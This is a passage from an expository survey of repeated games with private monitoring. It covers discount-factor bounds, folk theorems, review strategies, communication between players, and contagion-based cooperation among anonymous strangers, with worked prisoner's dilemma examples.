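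When signals are accurate, the bound is too weak. At ε = 0.1, it allows 90% mutual cooperation for δ as low as 0.336, although players with perfect monitoring need at least 0.5. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that it limits only how much payoffs vary, without accounting for the fact that a punished player can always get 0 by defecting.

### How close the bound is to sufficient

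Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse for public signals that give separate, independent information about each player. If detectability and the probability of each signal are large enough relative to 1 − δ, the players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than those of a single meeting. Together, the two results show that the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is the right measure, up to a constant factor. They don't show this for private signals that nobody pools, where players may have enough information between them and still fail to coordinate.

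The constant can be large. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate it for the same prisoner's dilemma when the players meet very often and see public signals. For both players to earn 0.9, the bound K/(1 + K) requires a ratio of at least 1.6, while their construction needs a ratio of 339. Part of this gap arises because the bound is weak near full cooperation. In a companion paper, they show that, for given signals, the distance between equilibrium payoffs and the edge of what is feasible can't shrink much faster than the square root of 1 − δ. Cutting 1 − δ by a factor of a hundred therefore brings players at most about ten times closer to that edge. Private signals and private strategies don't noticeably improve this rate.

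More frequent interaction is a borderline case. In the partnership that succeeds once a year on average if both partners work and once in ten years otherwise, detectability is 1.24 with annual reviews and 0.016 with weekly ones. For patient partners, moving from annual to weekly reviews also reduces 1 − δ to about a fiftieth of its annual value. The ratio of the two therefore stays roughly the same, so the theorem alone neither rules out cooperation nor guarantees it. Wolitzky says that partial cooperation is typically possible in such cases.

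Large groups can fail to meet the bound even when everybody is patient, because a shared signal may contain very little information about any one person. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) measure that information by channel capacity, the most that one period's signal can reveal about everybody's results. Under their assumption that some independent noise affects each person's result, cooperation is impossible if channel capacity per person is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, or about 0.00014 bits per person in a group of 7,000, so members would need a δ extremely close to 1 to cooperate.

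An earlier version, *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), also covers collective punishments such as price wars, in which everyone's continuation payoff rises and falls together. Such punishments can't support cooperation unless 1 − δ shrinks almost exponentially as the group grows. Quebec's maple syrup federation, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers, instead monitors each member's sales. It impounds the syrup of those who break its rules and can eventually seize their farms.

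### A minimum discount factor for every monitoring structure

A different argument applies when signals are accurate and the χ² bound is too weak. In *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) consider a player who plans to deviate in a certain period, whatever signals have arrived by then. Every equilibrium has to deter this plan, so the resulting limit doesn't depend on the signals.

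Suppose that in each period of a prisoner's dilemma both players cooperate with probability m, and each is the lone defector with probability x. A player who follows the equilibrium earns m + (1 + g − l)x on average. A player who defects from now on gets 1 + g today if the partner cooperates, which has probability m + x, and at least 0 afterwards. The equilibrium must therefore satisfy

m + (1 + g − l)x ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g)(m + x).

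If l is at least as large as g, the left side is no more than m + x, and the condition reduces to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that averaging over players and periods reduces every other equilibrium to this case. If δ is below g/(1 + g), both players get 0 in every equilibrium under every monitoring structure. Any cooperation therefore requires at least the discount factor that grim trigger requires under perfect monitoring, which is 1/3 in the running example.

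If g is larger than l, the floor drops to l/(1 + g). A player gains less by defecting on a partner who defects than on one who cooperates, so some defection reduces the temptation to cheat and lets less patient players sustain partial cooperation. With g = 1 and l = 1/2, for example, cooperation in every period needs a δ of at least 1/2, but the floor is only 1/4. By this argument, equal payoffs can be at most 0.857 each at δ = 0.4. Under perfect monitoring with a public random draw, players using pure strategies can reach 0.75. Some private signals might let them do better, since better information does not always help.

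### A game in which private signals beat perfect monitoring

Giving players more information about each other also gives them more ways to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses the column and player 2 the row. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | U | D | T | B |
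|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, −3 |
| **M** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
| **R** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −6, −3 | 0, 3 |

The discount factor is 1/6, so today's payoff has a weight of 5/6. Only U and L give the players a total payoff above 3, but player 1 can gain 1 today by switching from U to D. To deter this, player 1's expected continuation payoff must be at least 5 higher after U than after D. Only T and M give player 1 a high enough payoff, which is 6. The players must play T and M with probability at least 3/5 in the period right after U and L, because player 1 is too impatient to wait longer.

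Under perfect monitoring, player 2 sees that U and L have just occurred and can predict that T is now at least 60% likely. Against T, player 2 gets −3 from M and 3 from L. Even with the best possible future, M is worth at most 0 to player 2, while switching to L is worth at least 0.5. Player 2 therefore won't play M, and player 1 never gets the reward. The payoffs can't total more than 3 in any equilibrium, even with a mediator who privately recommends actions.

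Now suppose that player 2 can't tell U from D for certain. After U, player 2 always sees a signal *m*. After D, player 2 sees *m* or *r* with equal probability. The players follow a two-period cycle:

- In odd periods, player 1 plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, while player 2 plays L.
- In even periods, player 1 plays T after U and B after D, while player 2 plays M after *m* and R after *r*.

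When player 2 sees *m*, they think U and D were equally likely, and so expect T or B with equal probability. M and L are then both worth 0, so player 2 is willing to play M. Player 1 always gets the reward of 6 after U, so U is worth 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 5/6 × 6 = 2.5 over the cycle. D is worth the same, 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, so player 1 is willing to randomise. The total payoff averages 23/7, or about 3.29.

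The signal helps because it keeps player 2 from knowing when the costly period is coming. The example uses exact indifferences to keep the arithmetic simple, and Sugaya and Wolitzky say that small changes would make all the incentives strict. Even public signals can work similarly if the players' own past choices, which others can't see, determine what the signals mean.

### When perfect monitoring is at least as good

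The same paper gives a condition that rules out such cases in two-player games. For each player, let d be the largest one-period gain from deviating at any combination of actions, and let *u* be the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. A player who expects a continuation payoff of v after complying, and *u* forever after deviating, will follow any recommendation if

v ≥ *u* + [(1 − δ)/δ] × d.

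The cutoff δ* is the discount factor above which some feasible pair of payoffs satisfies this condition strictly for both players. When δ exceeds δ*, no private monitoring structure gives the players a better combination of payoffs than perfect monitoring with a mediator. In the example above, δ* is 0.76, far higher than the players' δ of 1/6.

In the prisoner's dilemma, d is the larger of g and l, *u* is 0, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1. In the running example, δ* is therefore 1/3. This means private signals can't improve on perfect monitoring with a mediator when the discount factor is above 1/3, and nobody can cooperate at all when it is below 1/3.

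The mediator is useful partly because recommendations are private. Players see every action but not each other's recommendations, so if one disobeys, the mediator can tell the other to punish without revealing that anyone disobeyed. To prove the result, Sugaya and Wolitzky start from an equilibrium in which players know only their own actions and recommendations, and then make the past public. When δ is above δ*, this can tempt at most one player at a time to deviate, because an efficient outcome can't give both players too low a payoff. The mediator then bases new recommendations only on what that player already knew, so the player can't exploit the newly public information.

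The result also limits what each player can earn. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe two firms that choose among four price levels. If both charge the high price, each earns 65. If one charges the low price while its rival charges the high one, it earns 90 and the rival earns 15. Each firm can guarantee itself 25, and the cutoff δ* is 5/13. At δ = 1/2, one firm does best by earning 90 today while its rival accepts 15. The rival must then expect at least 50 on average from tomorrow onward, which leaves the first firm with 75. The first firm's overall average is 82.5, and no monitoring structure can give it more. Under a folk theorem, very patient firms could earn up to 87.5.

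With more than two players, hiding information can help even above the cutoff. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct a five-player game with a δ of about 0.618, in which players 1 and 2 alternate between two roles. Players 3 and 4 would each deviate if they knew who had which role. Under perfect monitoring, everyone can see the pattern, but if only players 1 and 2 know who started, the others can't exploit it. For moderately patient players, the advantage over perfect monitoring is at most of order 1 − δ.

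Secrecy gives no such advantage in some standard models of cartels. In the 2018 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that perfect monitoring allows the highest joint profits for any number of firms that choose quantities, face linear demand and have no production costs. Hidden information helps by keeping random behaviour unpredictable, but these firms lose by randomising. Replacing random quantities with their averages raises joint profits and reduces the total temptation to cheat. The same holds for price competition with linear demand if the firms are patient enough to carry out the harshest punishment and their products aren't too closely linked.

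## What very patient players can achieve, with and without communication

The bounds in the last section limit what players can do at a given discount factor. Folk theorems for private monitoring hold the signals fixed and show that players can achieve almost everything once δ is close enough to 1, but the theorems don't specify how close δ must be.

### What the folk theorems state

Hörner and Olszewski (2006) proved that the folk theorem holds in general games if each player's signal almost always shows what the others did. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved it without requiring any particular accuracy, but only for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved it for general two-player games, even when signals are inaccurate and correlated.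 The players don't need to communicate or observe a public random draw. This result holds generically, meaning for all but exceptional signal probabilities, if each player has enough possible signals.

An earlier working paper with the same title, Sugaya (2011), states the result for any number of players. It applies to any payoffs inside the feasible set, not on its edge, that give each player strictly more than the others can hold them down to. For any such payoffs, there is a δ̄ below 1 such that, at every δ above δ̄, some sequential equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs. The result requires that each player's payoff can be varied separately and that each player has at least twice as many possible signals as there are actions across all players. The prisoner's dilemma has four actions across both players, so each would need eight signals, although the two-player proof needs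 only six. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a trader who sees only "good" or "bad" fruit, but it could cover one who grades each crate on a six-point scale.

Obara (2005) points out in *Folk Theorem with Communication* that conditionally independent signals are an exceptional case. A theorem about generic signals therefore doesn't automatically cover them, so Matsushima's result for the prisoner's dilemma remains useful.

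All three theorems show that a sufficient δ̄ exists but do not give its value, which depends on the payoffs the players want and on their signals. The χ² bound of Sugaya and Wolitzky implies that δ̄ must approach 1 as the signals become uninformative, so no single value works for every monitoring structure. Matsushima (2007), in *Tit-For-Tat Equilibria in Discounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, criticises earlier belief-free results for relying on players who hardly discount. The paper instead gives an explicit minimum discount factor for tit-for-tat, and in the donation game this minimum is the same as for the two-state strategy.

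### Counting signals over a long block

Matsushima's players use review strategies. In each long review phase, a player counts how often a particular bad signal occurs. If the count is too high, the player becomes likely to punish in the next phase.

Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, illustrates the idea with a daily signal that is good with probability 0.6 if the partner cooperates and 0.3 if the partner defects. One signal is weak evidence, but over a year a partner who always cooperates produces about 219 good signals, give or take 9, and one who always defects produces about 110, so the yearly count almost always distinguishes the two.

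These signals are too poor for the two-state strategy in the running example to work at any δ. Each bad signal would have to make the partner lose, on average, g/(p − q) = 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 days' payoff. With bad signals on 40% of days, honest players would lose 0.67 of the 1 they earn from cooperating.

Now suppose that a player counts the partner's good days for a year and deducts 1.67 only for each good day short of 250. The deduction takes the form of a higher chance of harsh treatment the following year. An honest partner falls about 31 days short, which reduces the partner's payoff by 0.14 a day, to 0.86. Each day's effort still matters, because one more good signal avoids a deduction of 1.67 unless the total has already reached 250. In a block a hundred times as long, random variation in the count is only ten times as large, so the target can be proportionally much closer to the expected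 count, and the loss falls to about 0.014 a day.

This saving requires patience, because a partner who has a very bad year may owe several hundred days' payoff, and the following years must be valuable enough to cover it. In this example, the yearly review needs a δ of roughly 0.999, and the hundred-year review needs roughly 0.99999. The exact figures depend on the scoring rule.

### Slacking once the count looks safe

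The score needs a ceiling. If players were penalized even after 250 good days, honest players would always face a substantial penalty, and the benefit of counting would disappear. But a partner who knew in November that the count had reached 250 would have no reason to cooperate in December.

With conditionally independent signals, this hardly matters, because a partner who cooperates learns nothing about the count during the year, and an honest partner reaches 250 good days less than once in a thousand years. A slightly larger deduction makes up for the small chance that today's effort is wasted.

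Correlated signals reintroduce the problem, because a player's own signals then help predict the other player's count. The problem can also run in the opposite direction, since a player who thinks they have already failed the review may stop cooperating too, as Matsushima (2002) explains in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*.

In that paper, two firms set prices secretly and each sees only its own sales. Their sales are correlated because both depend on whether the market is in a boom or a recession, which neither firm observes. Each firm counts a combination of sales levels that is equally likely in booms and recessions but more likely if the rival cuts its price, so the rival cannot use its own sales to predict the count. Low sales alone would be a poor measure of cheating because a rival with low sales would guess that the firm's sales were low too.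 A suitable combination almost always exists if the firms can distinguish enough sales levels, relative to the number of market conditions and of prices the rival can choose. Very patient firms can therefore sustain a full cartel without talking, contrary to Stigler's view that secret price cuts would undermine it.

Sugaya's construction handles more general correlation by letting the players coordinate during each phase. Each player has a generous strategy and a harsh one. At the start of a phase, both strategies are optimal whatever the partner has seen, as in a belief-free equilibrium, so a player can reward or punish the partner by choosing between them. The players first exchange messages about which strategies they are using, then go through several rounds of review, and finally report what they saw.

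During the phase, the players do have to estimate each other's histories. After an unusually lucky run, a player can no longer be deterred from defecting, so the partner needs to know when that player will switch. In the 2012 version, which allows talk, players announce at the end of each round what they will do in the next. If an announcement doesn't fit the partner's private history, the partner adjusts so that following it is still optimal, but penalizes the mistake. Players therefore have a reason to work out the right announcement and to follow whatever they announced.

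Players who cannot communicate must send these messages through their actions, for example by cooperating or defecting for an agreed number of periods. The partner sees the actions only through noisy signals and may misread the message. Much of the proof in the 2011 paper deals with such misreadings.

The 2012 theorem also applies when the signals are public, and it requires no more signals than the number of actions each player has. Sugaya concludes that the permanent loss in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership comes from considering only strategies based on public signals. If players are patient enough and also use their own past choices, which the partner can't see, they may avoid that loss.

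### Talking restores a shared history

If players can announce after each period what they saw, the announcements form a history that everyone knows. Players can then base punishments on this history as they would on public signals. Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima used this approach to prove folk theorems in 1998.

The reports are useful only if they are honest, which adds a second incentive constraint. Let w(r, s′) be a player's continuation payoff after reporting r when the others report s′. A player whose true signal is s will report it if, for every false report r,

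average of w(s, s′) ≥ average of w(r, s′),

where both averages use the probabilities of s′ given the player's own action and signal. The player must also have no incentive to defect and then lie about what happened.

Suppose two traders tell each other whether their crates arrived in good condition, and a report of a bad crate may end their cooperation. The trader who reports it loses as much as the partner does, so a trader who expects honest reports from the partner would rather not report a bad crate. But if nobody reports bad crates, nothing deters cheating.

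One solution is to make a player's payoff independent of that player's own report. If a third trader's report decides whether one trader pays another a fine, the third trader gains nothing by lying. The 1998 papers use this method, which requires at least three players. Kandori and Matsushima also require the remaining players' signals to show which of any two players deviated. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's 1996 solution has two other players observe each player perfectly and punishes both observers if their reports disagree.

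Obara's method also works for two players. If their signals are correlated, an honest report tends to fit the other player's report better than a false one does. In Obara's example, each player gets a noisy reading of a hidden result, and the reading is more accurate if that player cooperates. Comparing the reports can then reveal both lying and defection.

### What it costs to delay reports

In Compte's model, players keep their signals private for T periods and then report them all at once. As in a review phase, the advantage is that players can be judged on a whole block of evidence without learning during the block how they are doing. The idea goes back to Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's work on public signals.

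The running example shows the cost in patience. Suppose that a harbour inspector records every period whether both traders shipped good fruit, and is wrong 10% of the time. The inspector publishes the results only every T periods. If all T results are bad, the traders end their cooperation with probability φ, and otherwise they carry on. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the best payoff from this rule is

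1 − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T)] × (1 − p)g/(p − q).

When δ is near 1, the fraction in square brackets is about 1/T. The traders suffer the usual loss of 0.0625 once per block instead of once per period. The minimum discount factor rises at the same time:

| Periods between reports | Minimum δ for this rule | Payoff at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
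| 4 | 0.9984 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.987 |

With longer blocks, honest traders are very unlikely to get only bad results, but a single defection is also less likely to decide the outcome, so the punishment must be much larger to deter it. With ten periods between reports, 1 − δ must be less than two billionths. A rule based on the number of bad results may need less patience, but it would have to deter several defections in the same block.

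Correlated signals cause the same problem as in review phases. As Obara explains, a player may realise halfway through a block that punishment has become unlikely and start to cheat. Harsher punishments could prevent this, but they would reduce honest players' payoffs too much. Obara instead uses all the players' reports to build a test. The chance of a bad result is the same whatever signal an honest player has seen, but it rises if a player defects or lies. Players therefore can't tell from their own signals how the test is going, even though those signals are correlated with the other players' signals.

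### When talk makes a difference

Communication can make a large difference at a fixed discount factor, even though the folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can do without it. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, first limit what players can earn without communication. Every equilibrium without communication has the payoffs of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the single meeting, which is a probability distribution over the players' actions from which nobody could gain more than a small amount by committing in advance to one fixed action. That amount depends on δ and on the quality of monitoring.

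The donation game shows why such a limit exists. Suppose that one player's action can change the probability of the partner's signal by at most κ. If the player defects in every period, then after t periods this has changed the partner's chance of cooperating by at most tκ. The discounted average of tκ is κδ/(1 − δ), so permanent defection costs the player at most b times that amount. It saves c in every period in which the player would have cooperated. In equilibrium, the discounted share of periods in which a player cooperates therefore can't exceed

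(b/c) × κδ/(1 − δ).

Without communication, if b = 3, c = 1, κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, then in every equilibrium each player cooperates at most 27% of the time and their average payoff is at most 0.27.

But the players may learn much more by comparing their signals. Suppose that when both players cooperate, each signal is equally likely to be high or low, and the two match 95% of the time. If one player defects, the signals become independent and the partner's chance of a high signal falls to 49%. Neither player can learn much from one signal alone, but a mismatch strongly suggests defection.

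If the players announce their signals simultaneously each period, they can use tolerant grim trigger and treat a mismatch as a failure. A defector can match the partner's report at most 51% of the time, by always saying "low". With p = 0.95 and q = 0.51, the minimum discount factor is 0.546 and the payoff is 0.943. A player who has cooperated also does strictly best by reporting honestly, because a true report matches 95% of the time and a false one only 5%. The players can generate the public random draw themselves by including random numbers in their messages.

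Communication therefore helps most when individual signals are poor given how impatient the players are, but comparing the signals reveals cheating. In this example, the limit on cooperation without communication no longer binds once δ exceeds 0.971, which is consistent with the folk theorems. The example is extreme, since a high signal must be worth 300 more than a low one for the partner's cooperation to be worth 3 on average. The example suits markets where random swings in demand hide the effect of any one firm's price.

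Awaya and Krishna's 2016 paper on cartels applied the same idea to Stigler's model. Sales are closely correlated when firms charge similar prices, and a secret price cut weakens the correlation. Firms that compare sales figures can detect the weaker correlation even if neither could tell much from its own sales. Sharing sales figures may support higher prices even when nobody can verify them, which gives antitrust authorities a reason to be suspicious of such communication.

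### Strict incentives to tell the truth

In Kandori and Matsushima's main construction, players are honest although they would do equally well by lying. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024) instead require that, after every public history, a player who deviates in action, or in a message that affects future play, lose at least some fixed amount, measured in units of one period's payoff.

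They prove that very patient players can still approach every feasible payoff combination that gives each player at least what the others can hold them down to with pure strategies. The joint reports must make deviations detectable and show who deviated, except where deviating already lowers the player's current payoff by at least a required amount. In each player's best and worst outcomes, that player must also strictly prefer to comply even without future rewards. The prisoner's dilemma meets this last condition. A player does best by defecting on a cooperator, and can be held to 0 only when both defect. Switching to cooperation would lower the player's payoff by g in the first case and by l in the second, so in the running example the required loss can be as high as 0.5.

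Traders can't have a strict incentive to report their signals honestly if those signals are conditionally independent. A trader whose crate carries no information about the partner's signal expects the same consequences from a given report whether the crate was good or bad. The trader may therefore be willing to tell the truth, but can't strictly prefer to do so after both good and bad crates. If the signals are correlated, the partner's report provides a check on the trader's, which can give the trader a reason to report truthfully.

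Strict incentives leave some margin for mistakes about δ, but it is small relative to the payoff from the whole relationship, because a fixed loss in one period's payoff shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ when averaged over time. McLean and colleagues show that incentives can't be much stricter than this. If every deviation had to lower a player's average payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of δ, no equilibrium of this kind would exist once δ was high enough.

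## Cooperation among strangers without records

Partners who meet again can punish each other directly, but a trader who deals with a new stranger at every market and wouldn't recognise a past partner cannot make that threat. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that a community can still sustain cooperation when each member knows only their own experience.

In the standard model, an even number N of players pair off at random in every period to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees exactly what their partner did, but not who the partner was or what happened in other pairs. Under Kandori's contagion strategy, a player cooperates until they see a defection, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection turns the victim into a defector, who turns later partners into defectors, until nobody cooperates. A player who cheats a stranger is therefore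 punished once the defection spreads to the cheater's own later partners.

### The incentive constraint

Let m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on be the probabilities that a player who starts defecting meets a cooperator in that period, one period later, two periods later and so on. Each such meeting pays 1 + g, and meetings with other defectors pay 0. A player who cooperates gets 1 in every period, so contagion deters the first defection if

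(1 + g) × (1 − δ)(m₀ + δm₁ + δ²m₂ + …) ≤ 1.

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, call the discounted average of these probabilities the contact rate. The minimum discount factor for contagion is the δ at which the contact rate equals 1/(1 + g), which is 2/3 in the running example. With N = 2, a defector meets a cooperator only once, so the contact rate is 1 − δ and the condition becomes δ ≥ g/(1 + g), the same as for grim trigger.

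With four players, the first defector is certain to meet a cooperator, so there are two defectors in the next period. They meet each other with probability 1/3, and then nothing changes. Otherwise each meets a cooperator and all four players defect from then on. This gives m₀ = 1, m₁ = 2/3, m₂ = 1/3 × 2/3 and so on, with each later term a third of the one before. The contact rate is

(1 − δ)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

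Setting this equal to 2/3 gives δ² + 4δ/3 − 1 = 0, so the minimum δ is 0.535.

In a large population, the defectors rarely meet each other at first, so their number roughly doubles each period. The first defector exploits cooperators for about T = log₂N periods and gets almost nothing afterwards. Defecting is then worth about (1 + g)(1 − δ^T), and the condition becomes

δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is the grim-trigger condition with a "period" that lasts as long as the contagion takes to spread. The table gives the minimum δ in the running example. The last column is for players who recognise each other and use a separate grim trigger with each partner. They meet each partner once every N − 1 periods on average.

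| Population N | Minimum δ, contagion among anonymous players | Minimum δ, separate grim triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.945 | 0.999998 |

Increasing the number of players from a thousand to a million only halves the largest permitted 1 − δ, because the contagion takes twenty periods instead of ten. Wolitzky states that, in general, contagion deters the first defection whenever (1 − δ)·log N is close enough to zero. If (1 − δ)·log N is very large, no strategy can sustain cooperation, because a defection can affect at most 2^t players within t periods.

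### The temptation to slow the spread

If everyone follows the plan, nobody sees a defection, so a Nash equilibrium requires only the first constraint. A sequential equilibrium also requires players to want to defect once they have seen a defection. But a patient player may prefer to keep cooperating, because each partner they don't defect against may cooperate with them later.

Take the four-player case again. A player who has just been cheated knows that there are now two defectors, including themselves. Suppose they cooperate once more before starting to defect. With probability 2/3 they meet a cooperator and give up g, and with probability 1/3 they meet the original defector and lose l. In the first case their partner remains a cooperator for one more period, and the player has a 1/3 chance of meeting that partner next period and gaining 1 + g. Defecting at once is at least as good if

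(2g + l)/3 ≥ (2/3) × δ × (1 + g)/3.

In the donation game, this simplifies to c/b ≥ 2δ/9. The running example, with c/b = 1/3, satisfies it at every δ. But if the benefit is ten times the cost, players are willing to spread the contagion only when δ is at most 0.45. The first constraint requires δ to be at least 0.226, so contagion works only between these two values.

*Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) reports an experiment with groups of four, payoffs equivalent to g = l = 1/3, and a continuation probability of 0.95. With this group size and these payoffs, contagion requires a δ of at least 0.443, and the second constraint holds at every δ.

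Kandori solved this by assuming that l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large enough to deter players from doing so. Camera and Gioffré show that l ≥ N − 2 is enough at any discount factor. This condition is demanding in a large population because a player who has just been cheated has only a 1 in N − 1 chance of meeting the culprit next, so l barely affects the player's decision unless it is very large.

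With very patient players and very large populations, the temptation to cheat can have the same effect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that contagion is a sequential equilibrium in this limit if g and l are both at least some constant multiple of 1 + g, and is not one if both are below it. Sparing one partner leaves three defectors next period instead of four, which delays the contagion by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 of a period. The constant is therefore about 0.415, and the running example's ratio of 1/3 is too low. With 1,000 players, contagion in that example is a sequential equilibrium for δ from 0.89 to about 0.97, but not above.

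### Ellison's softer punishment

Ellison removed this upper limit in 1994 by making the punishment milder (Pei 2023, *Lecture 16*). After each period, a public random draw lets the contagion continue with probability q. Otherwise, an amnesty returns everyone to cooperation. Like the restarts in Bhaskar and Obara's partnerships, amnesties lower the effective discount factor, here to δq. In the running example with 1,000 players and δ = 0.99, setting q = 0.9 lowers it to 0.891, which satisfies both constraints.

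Some q always works if δ is above the minimum for contagion, and the proof starts by choosing q so that a player is exactly indifferent about being the first to defect. The only benefit of cooperating is that it keeps the partner from becoming a defector. For any fixed sequence of future pairings, one more defector today hurts the player later only through people whom that defector would reach and the existing defectors would not. The more defectors there already are, the fewer such people remain. A player who is indifferent when everyone else cooperates therefore strictly prefers to defect once somebody else has started. If the partner is already a defector, cooperating has no benefit and lowers the player's current payoff by l.

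Players without a public draw can again use separate threads. At δ = 0.99, eight threads give an effective discount factor of 0.923, inside the range. All the strangers must agree on which period belongs to which thread.

The argument relies on defection being the best action in a single meeting, whatever the partner does. This condition fails in a market where sellers choose quality and buyers decide whether to trust them. A buyer cheated by one seller still expects the next to be honest, and so would rather keep buying than spread the punishment. In Deb and González-Díaz's solution, buyers postpone punishment until they can believe that many sellers are already cheating.

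### What happens when people make mistakes

With Kandori's original strategy, one mistake eventually ends all cooperation. Kandori suggested that this fragility might be the main reason such norms are rare. Ellison's amnesties make the strategy more robust. Suppose each player is independently forced to defect with probability ε in each period. Ellison proved that, for a fixed population, the average payoff approaches the payoff from full cooperation if δ first approaches 1 and ε then approaches 0. The average wait for an amnesty stays bounded as δ rises (about nine periods in the running example with 1,000 players), so contagion is short on average, and it is rare when errors are rare.

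Wolitzky explains that players keep cooperating even after a long time without an amnesty, when somebody has probably made a mistake, because every cooperative partner they meet is evidence that no contagion is under way.

The order of the limits matters, because N stays fixed while errors vanish. With 1,000 players, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces a mistake every ten periods on average, about as often as an amnesty. At an error rate of 1%, there are ten mistakes in every period, and an amnesty achieves nothing. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, for a fixed error rate, players who can't talk cannot cooperate if (1 − δ)N^(1/4) is large, even if they recognise their partners. Cooperation in large populations then requires much more patience than under the condition on (1 − δ)·log N.

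### A few players who always defect

Ellison also acknowledged that contagion strategies would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected. An amnesty doesn't help for long if the same player defects again immediately. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that each player is, with fixed probability ε, a bad type who defects in every period. They prove that if partners are anonymous, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0 as the population grows, whatever the discount factor. The result applies even to the elaborate strategies that Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky used to prove a folk theorem for anonymous players who are all rational.

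To see why, suppose a rational player defects in every period. To the rest of the population, this player looks like one more bad type. For any given number of bad types in the donation game, a bad type earns at least 1 + g times as much as a rational player, because both meet equally cooperative partners and the bad type never gives up payoff to cooperate. Rational players therefore cooperate only if one extra defector sharply reduces cooperation. In a large population, the number of bad types varies too much by chance for one more to make a noticeable difference on average.

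For independent types, the theorem limits the rational players' average payoff to

(1 + g)/min{g, l} × the probability of the likeliest number of bad types among the other N − 1 players.

In the running example, where one player in twenty is a bad type, the limit is 0.17 for 1,000 players and 0.0055 for a million. The damage comes from uncertainty about the number of bad types. If everyone knew that exactly 50 of the 1,000 players were bad types, they could eventually detect a 51st persistent defector, and Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient players could then cooperate.

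Splitting into smaller groups reduces the risk that a group contains a bad type. A patient group of N people using contagion cooperates only if it has no bad types. If each person is independently a bad type with probability ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)^N. If the gains from trade are proportional to group size, the best size is about 1/ε. For example, if one person in twenty is a bad type, the best size is about 20, and a group of that size has a 36% chance of containing no bad types.

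### Recognising partners and talking about others

Players who recognise their partners can punish only the culprit. If they are patient enough to use a separate grim trigger with each partner, which requires (1 − δ)N to be small, a few bad types do little harm. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) examines whether third parties can help when any two players meet too rarely for this to work. They can't help if players don't communicate, and the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium then tends to 0 as (1 − δ)N tends to infinity.

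The proof is based on how fast a player can receive information. A partner either cooperates or defects, so their action conveys at most one bit. To learn something useful about each of N people, a player needs a number of bits, and therefore periods, proportional to N. If (1 − δ)N is large, punishments that far in the future are discounted to almost nothing. More precisely, after a player has observed k bits, one person's type can have changed those observations by only about √(k/(εN)) on average.

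In the running example with a million players, δ = 0.945 and one player in twenty a bad type, the inequalities in the proof imply that rational players cooperate at most about 8% of the time. If everyone is rational, contagion can sustain full cooperation at the same δ. According to Wolitzky's survey, showing each player a fixed number of extra facts per period, such as the latest actions of five random strangers, doesn't help.

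Talking before each meeting restores cooperation. In the simplest version, all players keep a blacklist of people they believe have defected against a rational partner. Partners exchange lists before they act, and each defects only against people on their list. The number of people who know about a defection roughly doubles each period, even if the culprit refuses to pass the news on, so everyone knows after a number of periods proportional to log N. This is no faster than under contagion, but the news identifies the defector. Rational players can then cooperate when (1 − δ)·log N is small, the same condition as for contagion without bad types.

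Blacklists form only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may still gain slightly by deviating. Punishing a cheat would put the punisher on a blacklist too, but players can avoid this by listing only those who defected while their partner cooperated. A harder problem arises if a player learns that almost everyone is a bad type, because the player then has little future cooperation to lose and would rather cheat any remaining rational partner. Even players who know that most people are rational may worry that a partner believes otherwise, and cooperation can unravel.

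In Sugaya and Wolitzky's exact equilibrium, players cooperate only after their conversations show that enough of the population is rational, and they excuse anyone who defects because of a failure to learn this. Players report honestly because their reports don't affect their own payoffs, as in the earlier results on communication between fixed partners.

The messages must be detailed. A blacklist needs one yes-or-no entry per person, so the number of possible lists doubles with each additional member. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that with far fewer possible messages, cooperation again fails when any two players rarely meet. They also assume that bad types speak in their own interest, so a bad type may lie to get a better deal but doesn't spread false accusations just to harm others. They leave open the harder case, in which bad types do spread such accusations.

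## Cooperation among strangers with records of past play

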